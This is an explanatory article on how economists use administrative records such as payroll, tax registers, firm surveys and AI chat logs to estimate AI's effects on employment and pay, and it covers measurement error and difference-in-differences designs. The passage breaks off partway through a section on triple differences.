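# Measuring the real-world effects of AI deployment with administrative microdata

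## What do administrative records show that surveys and experiments cannot?

Administrative microdata are records of individual people, jobs or firms that a government or company keeps to run something, such as a tax system, a payroll or a hospital, and that researchers later reuse. Economists have long worked with such records, for example to find out how public health insurance changes the number of hospital visits. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also used them to study how using artificial intelligence at work affects hiring, pay, productivity and errors. Almost none of these records were designed with AI in mind, and a tax return, for example, does not record chatbot use. Researchers therefore spend most of their effort linking the records to other information about who uses AI, or could use it, and then separating AI's effect from other changes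 in the economy over the same years.

Administrative data are usually defined by why they were collected. ESCWA's *Administrative data*, a glossary entry from the UN's commission for Western Asia, describes them as data originally collected for a non-statistical purpose, and adds that the agency running the programme controls how it collects and processes them. The records may therefore lack information that researchers need. For example, if an unemployment insurance office has no use for a worker's occupation, its files won't include it. The UN definition mostly concerns data from government bodies, but *Developing Statistical Frameworks for Administrative Data and Integrating It into Business Statistics*, by Cox, McLaren and colleagues, also includes transaction sources such as credit card data.

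A register is an administrative dataset that covers a whole national population, as in the Nordic countries. Linked employer-employee data connect workers to their employers over time, so researchers can follow hires, exits and pay.

### Government records and business records

In the United States, the basic government record of a job is the wage record. Employers file one for each employee after every quarter with their state's unemployment insurance office, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and the office uses it to run the insurance programme. The record contains the employee's name, Social Security number and wages, and only some states ask for more, such as occupation, work location or hours, according to the Niskanen Center's *The Case for Enhanced Wage Records*.

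States share these wage records with the Census Bureau, which removes names and replaces Social Security numbers with an internal code, the Protected Identification Key. The data represent a job as one key paired with one establishment in one quarter. A new pair means someone has started a job, and a pair that disappears means someone has left. The Census Bureau's *LEHD Data* describes the resulting database, which covers over 95% of US employment. The database contains little about each worker, however. Without hours, a drop in someone's quarterly earnings could mean a pay cut or a few weeks of unpaid leave. The records also arrive slowly, with BLS receiving preliminary ones about six months after the quarter and final ones after about nine.

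Payroll companies hold similar information because they need it to pay their clients' workers on time. ADP, a large American payroll company, serves firms that employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse a subset of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2026 paper with data through June 2026. No US government source provides equally detailed data nearly as quickly. ADP also maps job titles to standard occupation codes, so the researchers can identify, for example, software developers aged 22 to 25.

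ADP's payroll data cover only firms that chose to buy its service, so they are not a representative sample. Larger firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and occupations in which AI could do many of the tasks are overrepresented. Job titles are missing for roughly 30% of the sample, and where possible Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill them in with the same worker's most recent or next known occupation. They also keep only firms that appear in every month since January 2021, which excludes firms that opened or closed in between, and employment at the remaining firms grows faster than in the national statistics. The researchers report these limitations and test how much their results change. Records from card companies and health insurers have a similar limitation, because they cover only the purchases or claims of each company's own customers.

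### How a survey answer meets a pay record

Denmark has the clearest example of linking records because each citizen has a unique personal number. According to Nordic Labour Journal's *Denmark leads the way on statistics using microdata*, this number lets Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, combine nearly any registers, from education to employment. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used the number to link workers' answers about AI chatbots to their pay.

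1. An employer pays its staff and reports the wages to the tax authorities' income register, as the law requires at least once a month.
2. The tax administration sends these reports on daily. Statistics Denmark ties each job to a workplace with the help of its business register and, where the paid hours are missing or improbable, calculates a substitute. According to Statistics Denmark's *Statistical processing*, such substitutes made up about 15% of hours in 2008 and now usually make up less than 5%.
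3. Out of this comes a monthly file of every employee job in the country since 2008, with earnings, hours, occupation and industry.
4. From the registers the researchers drew random workplaces in 11 occupations, among them accountants, teachers and software developers. In late 2024 Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people at those workplaces to answer a questionnaire, through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. It covered whether they used chatbots at work, how often, and whether their employer encouraged it.
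5. Since the invitations went to people whom the registers already identified, each answer could carry a de-identified version of the personal number, and the same number sits on the pay record. Matching the two puts the answer and the job history in one row.

Researchers can link a marketing employee who reported daily chatbot use in November 2024 to administrative records of her earnings, hours, occupation and employer for each month since well before ChatGPT existed. A questionnaire alone could not produce this history, because few people can recall their hours in March 2021. Researchers can also follow her colleagues, including those who never answered the survey and those who have since left the firm.

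Of the 25,241 complete responses, 24,796 matched a register record, but nearly four in five of the people invited never gave a complete response. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for bias by comparing respondents with everyone invited, and found that respondents were about three years older but otherwise similar. They also randomised the size of a lottery prize, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes drew in a few more people, whose answers did not differ systematically from the rest. This is reassuring about people who respond to a larger prize, but less so about those who ignore every invitation.

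Linking the survey to the register also tests the register's accuracy. The two sources agreed on occupation for 87% of respondents, including 100% of teachers but only 69% of marketing professionals. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to the register, because firms generally do not update the occupation code when an employee changes role. Official records are therefore not always more accurate than surveys, and occupation, which most studies of AI and work depend on, is among their less reliable variables.

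### Three ways of looking at the same worker

| Evidence | What the researcher observes | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Speed and quality on a set task, with and without AI | The rest of the job, later pay, the employer's hiring |
| Survey | Who uses AI, for what, and how much time they think it saves | What would have happened without AI |
| Administrative records | Pay, paid hours, hires and exits over many years | Tasks, quality of work and, usually, AI use |

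Experiments assign the tool at random, so a difference in output has no other obvious explanation. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports gains of roughly 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in field experiments, where people do their real work. But over 70% of the experimental studies in the review concern simple, well-defined tasks. The studies also date from before autumn 2025 and mostly test GPT-based tools, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gains from the systems of late 2026.

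Administrative records avoid much of the error that arises when surveys ask people to judge how AI affects their own work. A worker who reports saving an hour a day is comparing that day with an imagined one without AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard take seriously the possibility that workers overestimate the benefit. Cole, Dhaliwal and colleagues point out in *Using Administrative Data for Research and Evidence-Based Policy* that administrative records can avoid the errors of memory and the wish to look good that distort surveys. The records also reduce the problem of people dropping out of a study, because employers keep payroll data whether or not workers answer questions. Surveys can still show changes in the working day that tax files don't record, such as teachers spending time detecting homework written by a chatbot.

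Administrative records also have gaps, which come from how variables are defined rather than from faulty recall. Statistics Denmark's *Statistical presentation* defines a paid hour as one that an employer has paid wages for or that a salary covers. If a chatbot helps an accountant on a fixed salary finish her reports by three o'clock, her registered hours stay the same whether she goes home or answers e-mail until five. A finding that AI left "hours" unchanged therefore concerns the hours employers paid for, and is weak evidence of how long salaried staff worked.

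### Why a faster task may leave pay and headcount alone

Part of the gap between the experiments and the records exists because an experiment often measures one task, while records cover all of a worker's tasks. Suppose writing reports takes up a tenth of the working week, and a chatbot cuts that time by 40%. An experiment on report-writing will find a 40% saving, but the working week gets only 4% shorter, or about an hour and a half, before subtracting any time spent checking the output.

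That hour and a half mostly goes into other work. In the Danish survey, 85% of users said they would spend time saved by a chatbot on other tasks, and fewer than 10% chose more breaks or leisure. Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI, such as reviewing its drafts or writing the office's rules for its use. The employer may well be getting more or better work from the same staff. Pay records cannot show this. Revenue records might, but they arrive later. Humlum and Vestergaard had job data through December 2024 but firms' financial accounts only through 2022.

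Wages move slowly even when output per worker rises. Most people in the occupations covered by the Danish study negotiate pay once a year, and collective agreements set teachers' pay. An employer also has to notice the gain and have some reason to share it. One that never bought or endorsed the tool may not want to reward its use, and an employee whose job has become easier may not ask for a raise. In standard theory, however, a worker in a competitive labour market who has become more productive through her own efforts could take that skill to a rival firm, so her pay ought to rise. How long that takes is an empirical question, and two years may be too short.

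How AI affects a firm's headcount depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If labour is the firm's only cost, AI raises output per worker by 10%, and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, then prices fall by about 10%. Sales rise by about 10ε%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The number of workers the firm needs therefore changes by about 10 × (ε − 1)%. The firm cuts about 5% of its staff if the elasticity is 0.5, hires about 5% more if it is 1.5, and keeps the same number if it is 1, although each worker produces 10% more in all three cases. Real firms have other costs and keep some of the saving as profit, but their headcount still depends on demand as well as productivity, so a flat or falling headcount does not measure how useful the technology is.

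### AI exposure and AI adoption

Administrative records seldom include AI use, so researchers have to add data from other sources on AI exposure or AI adoption. Exposure is a score for how far AI could do, or is observed doing, the tasks of an occupation. Adoption is actual use by a given worker, workplace or firm. A research review from Brookings, the Washington think tank, notes that several clerical and office occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize exposure scores for measuring what is technically feasible and ignoring the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how fast anyone adopts the technology.

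Exposure scores are still popular because they are easy to add to payroll data. Human or AI raters score each task in an occupation, and the researcher combines the scores and matches them to any payroll file that has occupation codes. Every accountant then gets the same score, whether their employer encourages chatbots or bans them. In the Danish survey, 43% of workers had an employer that encouraged chatbots and about 6% had one that banned them. US wage records mostly lack occupations, so researchers who use them need a coarser measure. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, assigns exposure to combinations of industry and state.

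The choice of comparison determines which effects a study can measure. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI captures its effects on employers that never used it, such as a firm that stops recruiting juniors because it expects to need fewer of them. It also captures any other differences between, say, accountants and plumbers, such as over-hiring in the pandemic or the ease of working from home. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't comes closer to what most people mean by the effect of AI. But firms choose to adopt, often for reasons that would affect their hiring anyway, and this comparison misses any change that AI causes across the whole market.

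Using exposure scores, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has declined among young Americans in exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard find a similar decline in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no sign that it is steeper at workplaces that encourage chatbots. These findings can both be right, because Danish employers may have cut junior hiring in the expectation that AI would do the work later, or because the economy weakened. An exposure score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

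## How do researchers know which firms and workers use AI?

Researchers link administrative records to measures of AI exposure and adoption drawn from task ratings, AI companies' chat logs, official surveys, payment data, and job adverts or résumés. These measures differ widely, and the choice of measure can change the size of an estimated effect and even its sign.

### Scoring what AI could do

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) introduced one of the most widely used exposure scores. It uses O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. Human raters, and separately GPT-4, judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. If 8 of an occupation's 20 tasks pass, its score is roughly 0.4. Researchers can score a firm by averaging over its staff. For example, if accountants score 0.4 and cleaners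 0.05, a firm with 60% accountants and 40% cleaners scores 0.26.

The Swedish DAIOE index tracks AI's results on benchmark tests year by year and links them to the abilities that each occupation requires. An occupation's score can therefore change over time, which suits registers that go back decades.

Economists have used such scores for years but have rarely checked whether they predict which firms adopt AI. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) tests this using two Danish firm surveys, from 2023 and 2024, linked to the national registers. The study scored 2,799 firms by the occupations they employed in 2015 and compared the scores with later use of machine learning, language processing, machine vision or voice recognition. About 31% of all firms used at least one of these technologies, and a firm one standard deviation higher on DAIOE was about 9 percentage points more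 likely to do so. The difference was about 4 points for the Eloundou score, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and under 1 point for a score based on patents.

This is weak evidence that DAIOE is the better index. Three of the four researchers helped build it, and the two estimates' margins of error overlap. The outcome also left out generative AI, the technology that Eloundou and her co-authors set out to rate.

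In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared exposure scores with the AI use that American workers report. A questionnaire about thousands of tasks would be too long, so they showed each respondent the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones the person did and which of those involved generative AI. In four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026, the scores they tested explained between 5 and 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores suggest, possibly because of data-privacy rules or modest technical skills, while people with a lot of autonomy at work used it more.

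Even a perfect occupational exposure score would miss much of the variation in AI use, because some workers in an occupation use AI and others with the same score don't. In most occupations fewer than half of workers used generative AI, and no single task had a usage rate above 70%. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that use also varied by country, with the share of workers using generative AI in 2024 ranging from under 3% to about 25% across 35 European countries. Exposure strongly predicted who used it, and did so more strongly among graduates and in countries where more people work at computers.

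### Reading the chat logs

AI companies can see what people ask their systems to do, and Anthropic uses this information to build the Anthropic Economic Index. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes the method. Software compares the text of each anonymised conversation with the descriptions of O\*NET tasks and assigns the conversation to the closest task. Adding up the conversations for each occupation's tasks gives that occupation's share of all conversations, which researchers match to employment data by occupation code.

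Software that assigns chatbot conversations to work tasks usually has the conversation but not the user's job, which produces odd results. Bick and colleagues report that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are assigned to the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include it. A lawyer polishing a contract is probably doing legal drafting, but her chat looks like editing. When Bick and colleagues compared task shares from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft logs with their own survey, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. Researchers including Brynjolfsson and colleagues have used such logs to measure exposure.

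The people in the logs are also unrepresentative of the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. Yin and Ogut tested how much this matters by running the same analysis on 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024, changing only the log used to calculate the exposure score. With Anthropic's earliest consumer data, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment after ChatGPT's release, compared with 0.22 points with the latest consumer data. In every release that had both consumer and enterprise data, switching to the enterprise data reversed the sign of the estimate.

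They explain this with a formula for what a regression finds when it uses the platform's score in place of true exposure:

estimated effect = true effect × λκ / (λ²κ + 1)

Here λ is how much the platform's score rises when true exposure rises by one unit, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the noise in the score. Suppose κ is 4. If λ is 1, the regression estimate is 80% of the true effect, the usual bias from a noisy measure. If heavy use by programmers pushes λ up to 2, the estimate is only 47% of the true effect. Since λ depends on who uses the platform, it changes with prices, product launches and corporate contracts, and collecting more conversations doesn't fix this.

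Yin and Ogut correct for this by reweighting each occupation to its share of the workforce. This shrank the estimated employment effect by 93% for the Anthropic score, leaving it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% for a score based on Microsoft Copilot. Reweighting can't correct for differences in what people within an occupation use AI for. Workers whose jobs AI has taken over completely also don't appear in any log, because they no longer open chats about that work, so logs are better evidence about workers AI helps than about workers it replaces.

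### Asking firms

The US Census Bureau asks employers about AI in two surveys, which Goldschlag compares in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. One of them, the Annual Business Survey, goes to between 300,000 and 850,000 businesses and has room for detailed questions. But the bureau includes AI questions only in some years, and the answers are about two years old when it publishes them. The 2023 edition covered 2020 to 2022, almost all of which was before ChatGPT's release.

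The bureau publishes results from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey much faster, every two weeks. It splits a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys each panel once every 12 weeks. Only 10 to 15% of businesses respond. Because the bureau draws the samples for both surveys from its list of employers, it knows which firm gave which answer, and Goldschlag wants it to link the answers to job records.

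Between November 2025 and early 2026 the bureau added a longer set of AI questions, which about 117,000 businesses answered. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Those firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60% used AI.

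Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). When the bureau asked about workers' tasks instead of business functions, 23% of firms reported some use. Some firms had staff using AI without any formal adoption, and others had adopted it in a function without workers using it for their tasks. On the survey's regular question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 and reached 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

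A yes-or-no label based on these answers puts a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot in the same group as a bank that uses AI in ten departments. The label's accuracy also depends on respondents knowing whether their firm uses AI. In the Danish firm surveys, 23% of respondents did not know whether their firm used the four technologies, and Pulito and colleagues counted those firms as non-adopters.

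### Following the money and the hiring

A subscription to an AI service leaves a payment record. Ramp, a US provider of corporate cards and bill payment, can see which of its clients pay AI vendors, when they started, and how much they spend. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, date a firm's adoption to the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI, which excludes an employee's one-off trial. To follow headcount after adoption, they matched 21,559 firms to job histories that the data company Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles.

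Payment records show when a firm adopted AI and how heavily it uses it, which the Census survey's yes-or-no question cannot. TechInformed (2026) reports that the median adopter among Ramp's clients spent $12 per employee a month, while the top 1% of adopters spent a median of $7,401. Ramp now focuses on measuring spending per employee rather than counting adopters because, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the share of businesses using AI is approaching 100%.

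Spending data such as Ramp's misclassify firms as non-adopters if their staff use free chatbots or their own accounts, or if their existing software has gained AI features. Ramp's clients are also unusually keen on technology. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) estimates that 50.4% of them paid for AI in March, compared with a government estimate of 18.9%. Kharazian and colleagues, who all work for Ramp or Revelio, acknowledge that the firms in their sample are a selected group, and that adopters were already larger and growing faster than the rest.

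Firms that build their own AI have to hire people to do it, so researchers can identify them from job adverts and résumés. Babina, Fedyk and He measured firms' investment in AI from the job histories of 535 million people and from 180 million vacancies. Goldschlag cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who apply the idea to generative AI by classing a firm as an adopter when it advertises for a "GenAI integrator".

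Job adverts miss firms that just buy AI licences for all their staff, and this matters most for small firms. In the Danish data, AI developed in-house accounts for only 30 to 37% of adoption among firms with up to 100 employees, but for over half among larger ones. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that such datasets can lead to different conclusions because they capture different things, such as whether a firm invents AI or uses it, and whether it builds the capability itself or outsources it.

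### From 9 to 78 percent

Goldschlag finds that estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%. The 78% comes from executives who answered the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, one of three surveys that *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares. The figures below cover the last months of 2025, except the 32% figure, which also covers January 2026.

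| What the figure counts | Where it comes from | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | Census Bureau survey, old wording | about 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | Census Bureau survey, new wording | 17–18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Census Bureau's AI supplement | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | Workers, in the survey run by Bick and colleagues | 41% |
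| Businesses paying for AI | Ramp's payment records | 45% |
| Firms using large language models, weighted by employment | Executives, in the Atlanta Fed survey | 54% |
| Firms using any of seven AI technologies, weighted by employment | Executives, in the Atlanta Fed survey | 78% |

Question wording accounts for part of the range. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", and the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to 17%. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only for marketing could now say yes. Very little of the rise can be real growth. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* records a pause in collection from 6 October to 16 November. The old measure had been growing by about a third of a point a month, so growth during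 the pause explains perhaps half a point of the rise. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) shows no change in the share of its clients paying for AI that November.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the rise with European data, which suggested it would be even bigger. The main European survey asks firms whether they use any of eight named technologies for any business purpose. On average, five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it for production. Applied to the American figure of 7% in early 2025, that ratio gives 34%, twice what the new question found. The paper suggests that a list of named technologies may remind firms of uses that a general question doesn't, but part of the gap remains unexplained. It still concludes that the apparent gap between worker and firm surveys was mostly caused by the old question, which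 seems a stronger claim than its numbers support.

Weighting matters because most firms are small. Allen reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but have only 27% of the jobs. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms, have 56% of the jobs, and use AI most. He considers differences in sampling and in the unit counted the biggest reason the surveys disagree. The Census supplement allows a rough check because it reports AI use weighted both by firm and by employment. Weighting by employment raises its estimate from 18 to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures, so most of the gap must come from something other than weighting.

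Estimates of AI use probably depend on who answers the survey. The Atlanta Fed asks senior executives, who know more about the whole company than whoever fills in a Census form. In the Census survey, 10 to 11% of respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. When Pulito and colleagues asked Danish workers whether their workplace used AI, 53% of managers said yes, compared with 24% of production workers. Allen notes that executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Few executives take part, too. The Atlanta Fed had 1,032 responses on AI, and a speaker in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) questioned how well such samples can represent six million firms.

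Allen would use the Census survey for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the worker survey for the share of people who use generative AI in their jobs, and the executive survey as an upper bound on how many have access to it at work. These choices are sensible for describing adoption, but comparing adopting firms with the rest is harder because researchers must classify each firm correctly.

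### What wrong labels do to an estimate

Suppose AI lowers headcount by 4% at firms that use it, and every firm would otherwise have grown by 1%. A researcher labels each firm an adopter or a non-adopter, but some labels are wrong. Of the firms labelled adopters, 90% use AI. So do 40% of the firms labelled non-adopters, perhaps because staff use chatbots that the survey respondent had never heard of.

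- Headcount at labelled adopters changes by 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6%.
- Headcount at labelled non-adopters changes by 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.6%.
- The measured gap is −2.6 − (−0.6) = −2%, half the true effect.

In general,

measured gap = (a − b) × true effect

where a is the share of labelled adopters that use AI and b is the share of labelled non-adopters that do. In the example, (0.9 − 0.4) × (−4%) = −2%. A bigger sample would only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong number. If the researcher knows a and b, she can divide the measured gap by a − b to recover the true effect, but the margin of error grows in the same proportion. A range of −3 to −1% becomes −6 to −2%.

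The formula assumes that headcount would have changed at the same rate in both groups without AI, that AI use at one firm does not affect headcount at another, and that the average effect is the same for users in both groups. The last assumption is doubtful, since firms with hidden use probably use AI less. If the effect at those firms were only −1%, the measured gap would be −3.6 − (−0.4) = −3.2%, much closer to the truth.

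Real labels can be better or worse than in the example. In the Danish survey, 46% of firms said they did not use the four technologies and 23% didn't know. If a study counted both groups as non-users, but half of the "don't know" firms did use the technologies and everyone else answered correctly, b would be about 17% and the study would measure 83% of the true effect. The American disagreement could cause a much larger error. Suppose the executives are right that firms with 78% of employment use AI, and a researcher relies on Census labels, which cover 32%. Even if all the firms labeled as adopters do use AI, so do firms with 46 of the remaining 68 percentage points of employment. Then b is 68%, and a true effect of −4% would be measured as −1.3%.

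All of this shrinks the estimate towards zero, provided that the errors are unrelated to the outcome. They may well be related. Suppose that in the first example the 10% of labelled adopters that don't use AI are firms that cut a tenth of their staff because of weak sales and blamed AI in the survey. The labelled adopters' headcount would then fall by 3.7%, and the measured gap would be −3.1% instead of −2%, although AI had no part in the extra job losses.

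## How can AI's effect be separated from everything else that changed?

Even if researchers knew exactly which firms and workers used AI, no record would show how many people those firms would have employed without it. Researchers have to estimate that number from other jobs or firms, and the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that those jobs or firms show what would have happened without AI. That assumption is hard to defend for generative AI because OpenAI released ChatGPT during several other large changes to office work.

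### What else was happening

The US Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). When borrowing costs more, firms put off expanding and hire fewer beginners. Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the rate increase explains the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does. Google has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument rests mostly on dates that anyone can check.

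The pandemic hiring boom ended at about the time ChatGPT was released. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020. That lead was gone by November 2022.

Remote work is a slower change. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may have less reason to hire them. Most jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Only two such occupations fall in the least exposed fifth, so researchers have few remote jobs with little exposure to AI to use as a comparison.

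Education is just as closely correlated with exposure. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has a workforce with more than 35% graduates, so if the supply of graduates grew, or pandemic schooling left them less well prepared, employment would change mainly in exposed jobs. Rising college enrolment can also look like job loss. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* gives the example of a fall in the employment rate of young adults without degrees because more of them have gone to college. Payroll records have a similar weakness, since a student who would otherwise have held a full-time job doesn't appear in them.

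Brookings adds tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers to the list of differences between occupations. A 2022 change in US tax law also stopped firms from immediately deducting the full cost of research, including software development. Asking companies doesn't settle the matter, because a chief executive may prefer to blame a hiring freeze on AI rather than admit to having over-hired.

### Exposed jobs against the rest

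The commonest design is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in exposed occupations with the change in less exposed ones:

effect = (E_after − E_before) − (L_after − L_before)

E is employment in exposed jobs and L is employment in less exposed jobs. Suppose that exposed jobs go from 100 to 90 after November 2022, while less exposed jobs go from 100 to 105. The estimate is −10 − 5 = −15 points. With many occupations and months, researchers get the same comparison from a regression:

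y_ot = a_o + m_t + β × (Exposed_o × After_t) + error

Here y_ot is employment in occupation o in month t, a_o is the occupation's usual level, and m_t captures anything that affects all occupations equally in that month. The term in brackets equals 1 for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β is the −15.

The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed alike without AI. A recession that cuts employment by 3% in both groups doesn't bias the estimate, because it cancels when one group's change is subtracted from the other's. A rise in interest rates that hurts software firms more than hospitals doesn't cancel, and neither do remote work or changes among graduates.

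Researchers try to isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations that differ in their exposure to AI but are similar in other respects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate the change in employment between November 2022 and June 2026 for each of about 600 occupations, then control for sensitivity to interest rates, scope for remote work and the share of graduates. Among workers aged 22 to 25, controlling for interest-rate sensitivity leaves the gap between more and less exposed occupations almost unchanged, controlling for remote work narrows it slightly, and controlling for the share of graduates halves it.

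The interest-rate test is weaker than it looks because it uses a sensitivity score that other economists estimated from rate changes before 2020, and that score mostly reflects industries that make or build things, such as construction. It may therefore miss how the 2022 rises affected software and consulting. It also gives workers of all ages the same score, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. The remote-work result is also disputed. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, find that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. One difference is that the payroll study identifies juniors by age,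 while Lambert and Schindler use a seniority label attached to the role.

There are two possible reasons why controlling for the graduate share halves the gap. If something else happened to graduates, such as disrupted schooling, the smaller gap is closer to AI's effect. But generative AI is best at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, so the graduate share may partly measure exposure to AI, and controlling for it would then remove some of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which is reasonable, but the range doesn't account for other causes.

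### Why a 15-point gap is not 15 lost jobs

Total employment in the invented example fell by only 5 jobs, from 200 to 195, although the gap between the two groups was 15 points. It would also be wrong to conclude that AI destroyed 5 jobs. Even if parallel trends holds exactly, so that both groups would have ended at the same number without AI, that number can't be found in the records. The table shows four possibilities.

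| Jobs in each group without AI | AI's effect on exposed jobs | AI's effect on less exposed jobs | AI's effect on all jobs | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | −5 | +10 | +5 | −15 |
| 97.5 | −7.5 | +7.5 | 0 | −15 |
| 105 | −15 | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| 110 | −20 | −5 | −25 | −15 |

In the first row, AI creates new demand, for example because cheaper services leave customers with more to spend elsewhere. In the second row, AI changes where people work but not total employment. Some young people who would have become junior analysts take jobs in hospitals or shops instead. Each move lowers one group's headcount and raises the other's, so the comparison counts it twice. In the last row, people who lose office jobs spend less in restaurants, which then cut staff too.

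If N is the number each group would have reached without AI, the gap is (90 − N) − (105 − N) = −15 for every N, and AI's total effect is 195 − 2N. The gap equals the number of jobs lost only if AI has no effect on the less exposed group, as in the third row. A bigger dataset doesn't help, because the subtraction removes N no matter how precisely the researcher measures the rest.

The best-known American estimate is relative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed jobs. Total employment in that age group fell by 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones. The age group makes up less than a tenth of their sample.

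To get from a gap between groups to a total effect, economists need a general-equilibrium model, which works out how wages, prices and people's choice of job adjust together. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, build such a model, in which workers have several skills, choose occupations and learn on the job, and estimate it from data that follow people over time. The total it produces is only as believable as its account of how easily workers change occupations, for example from bookkeeper to nursing assistant.

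### Following the gap month by month

A single before-and-after figure hides when the gap opened. An event study estimates a separate gap for every month:

y_ot = a_o + m_t + Σ_k β_k × (Exposed_o × Month_k) + error

Month_k equals 1 in month k and 0 otherwise, and the researcher sets β to zero in a baseline month, usually the last one before the event. The design still assumes parallel trends, but researchers can test part of that assumption. If the two groups moved together before the event, the β for every month before the baseline should be close to zero. Researchers cannot test whether the groups would have kept moving together afterwards without the event.

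US payroll data fail this test because of the pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the boom had already unwound by November 2022. The gap has fallen by about 30 points since its mid-2020 peak. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below their 2018–19 position. If the boom were simply unwinding, the decline should have stopped at the old level, and it continued after interest rates had peaked and started to fall. This is a good argument against a temporary shock, but a much weaker one against remote work or disrupted schooling, which could go on lowering junior hiring for years. The researchers name both as plausible contributors.

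Iscenko and Curto Millet question whether AI could have reduced hiring so quickly. The payroll study dates the turning point to November 2022, and almost half of the decline it first reported had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused this, firms would have had to try a new chatbot, decide they needed fewer juniors and stop hiring them within seven months. Brookings notes that data on job adverts also show exposed occupations weakening before ChatGPT's release. Sweden's central bank also began raising interest rates months before the release, so Swedish registers allow a similar timing test.

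Researchers have to judge when AI's effects could have begun. Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, apply difference-in-differences to records covering nearly all US employers and find effects starting in 2021, when AI tools for businesses came onto the market. They interpret this as AI arriving earlier than most people think. In a study that dates AI's arrival from the release of ChatGPT, the same changes would be a pre-trend and a reason to doubt the result. Johnston and Makridis also control for anything that affects a whole state or industry in a given year, which accounts for a slump across the technology industry but not for differences between occupations within it.

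### Using older workers as a check

If higher interest rates or a tax change made firms need fewer programmers, older programmers should suffer too. A triple difference uses this by subtracting the gap for older workers from the gap for young ones:

effect on the young = (gap for young workers) − (gap for older workers)

In regression form,

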